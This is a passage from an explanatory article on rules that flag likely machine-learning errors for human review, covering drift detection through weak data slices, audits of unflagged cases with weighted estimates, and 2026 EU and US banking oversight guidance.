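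Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, have studied this kind of assignment with limits on each analyst's workload. Their public experiments use synthetic bank account applications and simulated analysts. Simulation lets them try many ways of dividing the same cases, which would be impractical with real staff. But because the analysts' strengths and weaknesses are assumed, the results can show that one assignment method is better than another under those assumptions, but not how many errors a bank's own team would catch.

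### Rules that people write in advance

Hand-written rules such as the Stanford team's model assertions can work before anyone has collected errors. The assertion about flickering objects compares neighbouring frames of a video, so a learner that receives one row per frame, with no column about those before and after, could not learn it.

Policy rules are another hand-written layer. Suppose a lender raises the minimum time in a job from six months to a year. Its model learned from loans made under the old policy, so it will keep approving people who have been in their job for eight months. The lender can write a rule that refuses those applications or refers them to a loan officer. IBM researchers proposed a similar layer in 2021, in which users edit rules that describe a model's decisions and the edits take effect without retraining. Learning such a rule from the model's errors would be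 slower, because enough of its decisions would first have to be labelled wrong under the new policy.

Learning rules automatically is useful for finding weaknesses that nobody suspects. An engineer could easily have written a rule about long crash traces, but only after suspecting that length mattered. FreaAI's trees cover far more combinations of features than a person would think to check. A learner also measures the error rate for each condition, whereas the author of a handwritten rule may not know how often it flags correct labels.

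A learned rule can become useless when the model or the population of cases changes, because it describes the mistakes of one model on one population. A rule based on a fact about the world, such as that a car can't briefly vanish, should hold for any model.

### Detecting change without new labels

The features of new cases are available at once, but their labels often arrive late. *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* therefore uses the features to look for drift, a change in the incoming data or in the model's performance. The method takes slices of the data, each defined by a condition on the features, where the model had an unusually high error rate. It then compares how many cases fall into these slices in the old data and the new. The slices may come from a learner such as FreaAI or from people.

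If nothing has changed, each slice should contain about the same share of the cases in both datasets. In the invented example of the bank's text classifier, 300 of 10,000 descriptions, or 3%, are short and commercial. Suppose the figure for a later month is 450 out of 10,000, or 4.5%. A standard test divides the difference by the variation expected from chance:

z = (π₂ − π₁) / √(π(1 − π)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

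Here π₁ and π₂ are the two shares, π is the share in both months combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The result is about 5.6, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

The bank can then estimate the effect on the model's error rate. The model was wrong on 40% of the short commercial descriptions and about 0.8% of the rest. If those rates still hold, the model now makes about 259 errors instead of 200, and its error rate has risen from 2% to 2.6%. A rule that flags short commercial descriptions also creates 50% more review work.

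*Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) points out that a change in the size of a weak slice is more likely to affect accuracy than a change flagged by a general test. A bank's data change in many harmless ways, and an alarm about each would waste the team's time. The paper also states that the method assumes the slice rules remain stable, so that the slices still mark where the model does badly.

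The test can't detect a failure of that assumption. Suppose the share of short commercial descriptions stays at 3%, but clients start using new abbreviations and the model is now wrong on 60% of those descriptions. The model makes 260 errors, almost exactly as many as before, but the test raises no alarm because the slice hasn't grown. It also doesn't react to a new weakness outside the known slices, unless that weakness changes their shares.

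A team that checks many slices every month also needs to correct for multiple tests to avoid frequent false alarms, though the correction makes smaller shifts easier to miss. Even a real alarm is only a reason to label some of the new cases.

### When only flagged cases get true labels

The new labels that review produces come almost entirely from cases the rule already flags, so a business that monitors its model with those labels alone learns little about how the model performs on the rest.

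A hypothetical business with the same proportions as the toy example handles 10,000 cases a month. The rule flags 990 cases, including 210 errors, and leaves 290 errors among the other 9,010. If reviewers correct every flagged error, 2.9% of all cases are still wrong. A new product then adds 400 cases a month. The model is wrong on 120 of them, and the rule flags none.

The reviewers' records still show 210 errors in 990 cases. But 410 of the 10,400 cases are now wrong after review, an error rate of 3.9%, which is above a 3% limit. Relearning the rule from the reviewers' labels wouldn't help, because every labelled error satisfies the old rule and the labels include no examples from the new product. A learner can only divide the old attention set more finely.

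A random audit of unflagged cases solves this. If the business labels 500 of the 9,410 unflagged cases, it will find about 22 errors on average. About six will be among the 21 audited cases from the new product, an error rate near 30%, compared with 3% in the rest of the audit. This difference gives analysts reason to label more cases from the new product before adding it to the rule.

Pooling the audited cases with the flagged ones without weights would overstate the model's error rate. Together they contain about 232 errors in 1,490 cases, or 15.6%, while the true rate is 6%. The business labelled only about one unflagged case in 19, so each audited case has to count for 9,410/500, or about 19 cases. With these weights, the estimated total is about 624 errors, close to the true 620. But a single chance error in the audit then counts as much as about 19 flagged errors, so a learner can mistake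 it for a weak slice unless the team sets a minimum number of audited cases.

The team can use the same audit to compute an exact binomial bound on the error rate among unflagged cases, provided it didn't use those cases to choose the rule. A practical approach is to reserve part of each month's audit for testing and use the rest for learning.

When the model is updated, the team needs a new rule but can reuse its stored labelled cases, because the true label of a loan or a product doesn't depend on the model. The team can run the new model on those cases, mark which predictions are right, and learn a rule from the new errors within minutes. It can also apply the old rule to those errors to see whether it still works.

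Stored cases can't be used to test the rule for a new model if the developers have trained the model on them, because it will make hardly any errors on them. Developers will want the reviewers' labels for training, since they come from cases that the model often gets wrong. If they use all of them, the people who maintain the rule have nothing to test it on. Setting aside a random share of the labelled cases before each retraining leaves some for testing, although the developers then have less data for repairing the model.

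Successful retraining also makes the old rule obsolete sooner, as the repairs at Facebook did. When a rule sends many of the model's errors to reviewers, their labels help the model stop making those errors.

### What the law and bank supervisors ask of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, which experiments have found in people who see a model's label. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud.

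An attention rule could help a provider meet these duties because it describes in readable terms where a model is unreliable, but it would not be enough by itself. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to override the output in any particular situation, so a procedure that let staff open only the flagged cases would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The article sets no maximum error rate, and for most systems it doesn't require a person to check every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

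These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

US bank regulators rely on less demanding guidance. In April 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

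The guidance describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Where performance has declined, it mentions overlays, adjustment or redevelopment. It doesn't require human review of individual decisions. A bank could treat an attention rule as an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output. Audits of unflagged cases would supply some of the real outcomes needed for the comparison.

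It is less clear whether the rule itself counts as a model. The guidance excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical theory behind their design or use. A lender's hand-written minimum for time in a job would normally not count. The rule "age is 60 or more" is just as simple to apply, but if a bank learned it through thousands of statistical comparisons, there is a good argument that its design rests on statistical theory. A cautious bank would validate and monitor the learned rule along with the model.

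The April guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some autonomy. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives examiners a framework for those systems. The federal government now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". According to the law firm Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), conventional models remain under the earlier guidance. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but examiners may refer to it when assessing them.

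The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy. It calls for closer attention to real-time credit decisions and to systems that release fraud holds. Systems that release holds matter for any review scheme because they determine which payments no person will review.

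Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that, for uses with serious consequences, examiners may consider whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Having a person approve each flagged case may therefore not be enough. A reviewer who receives 99 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, including the time to open the file and record a decision. If checking an applicant's income takes a phone call, a reviewer with the authority to correct the model will often not have time to do so.

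Examiners had begun asking about oversight before the framework appeared. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that routine examinations covered human oversight of AI and that regulators wanted banks to map their use of AI in lending and sanctions screening. By October, regulators were also asking whether people remain involved in key decisions and whether banks can trace what their AI agents decided, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that uses attention rules can prepare for such questions by recording which version of the rule flagged each case, how the model labeled it, and what the reviewer changed.
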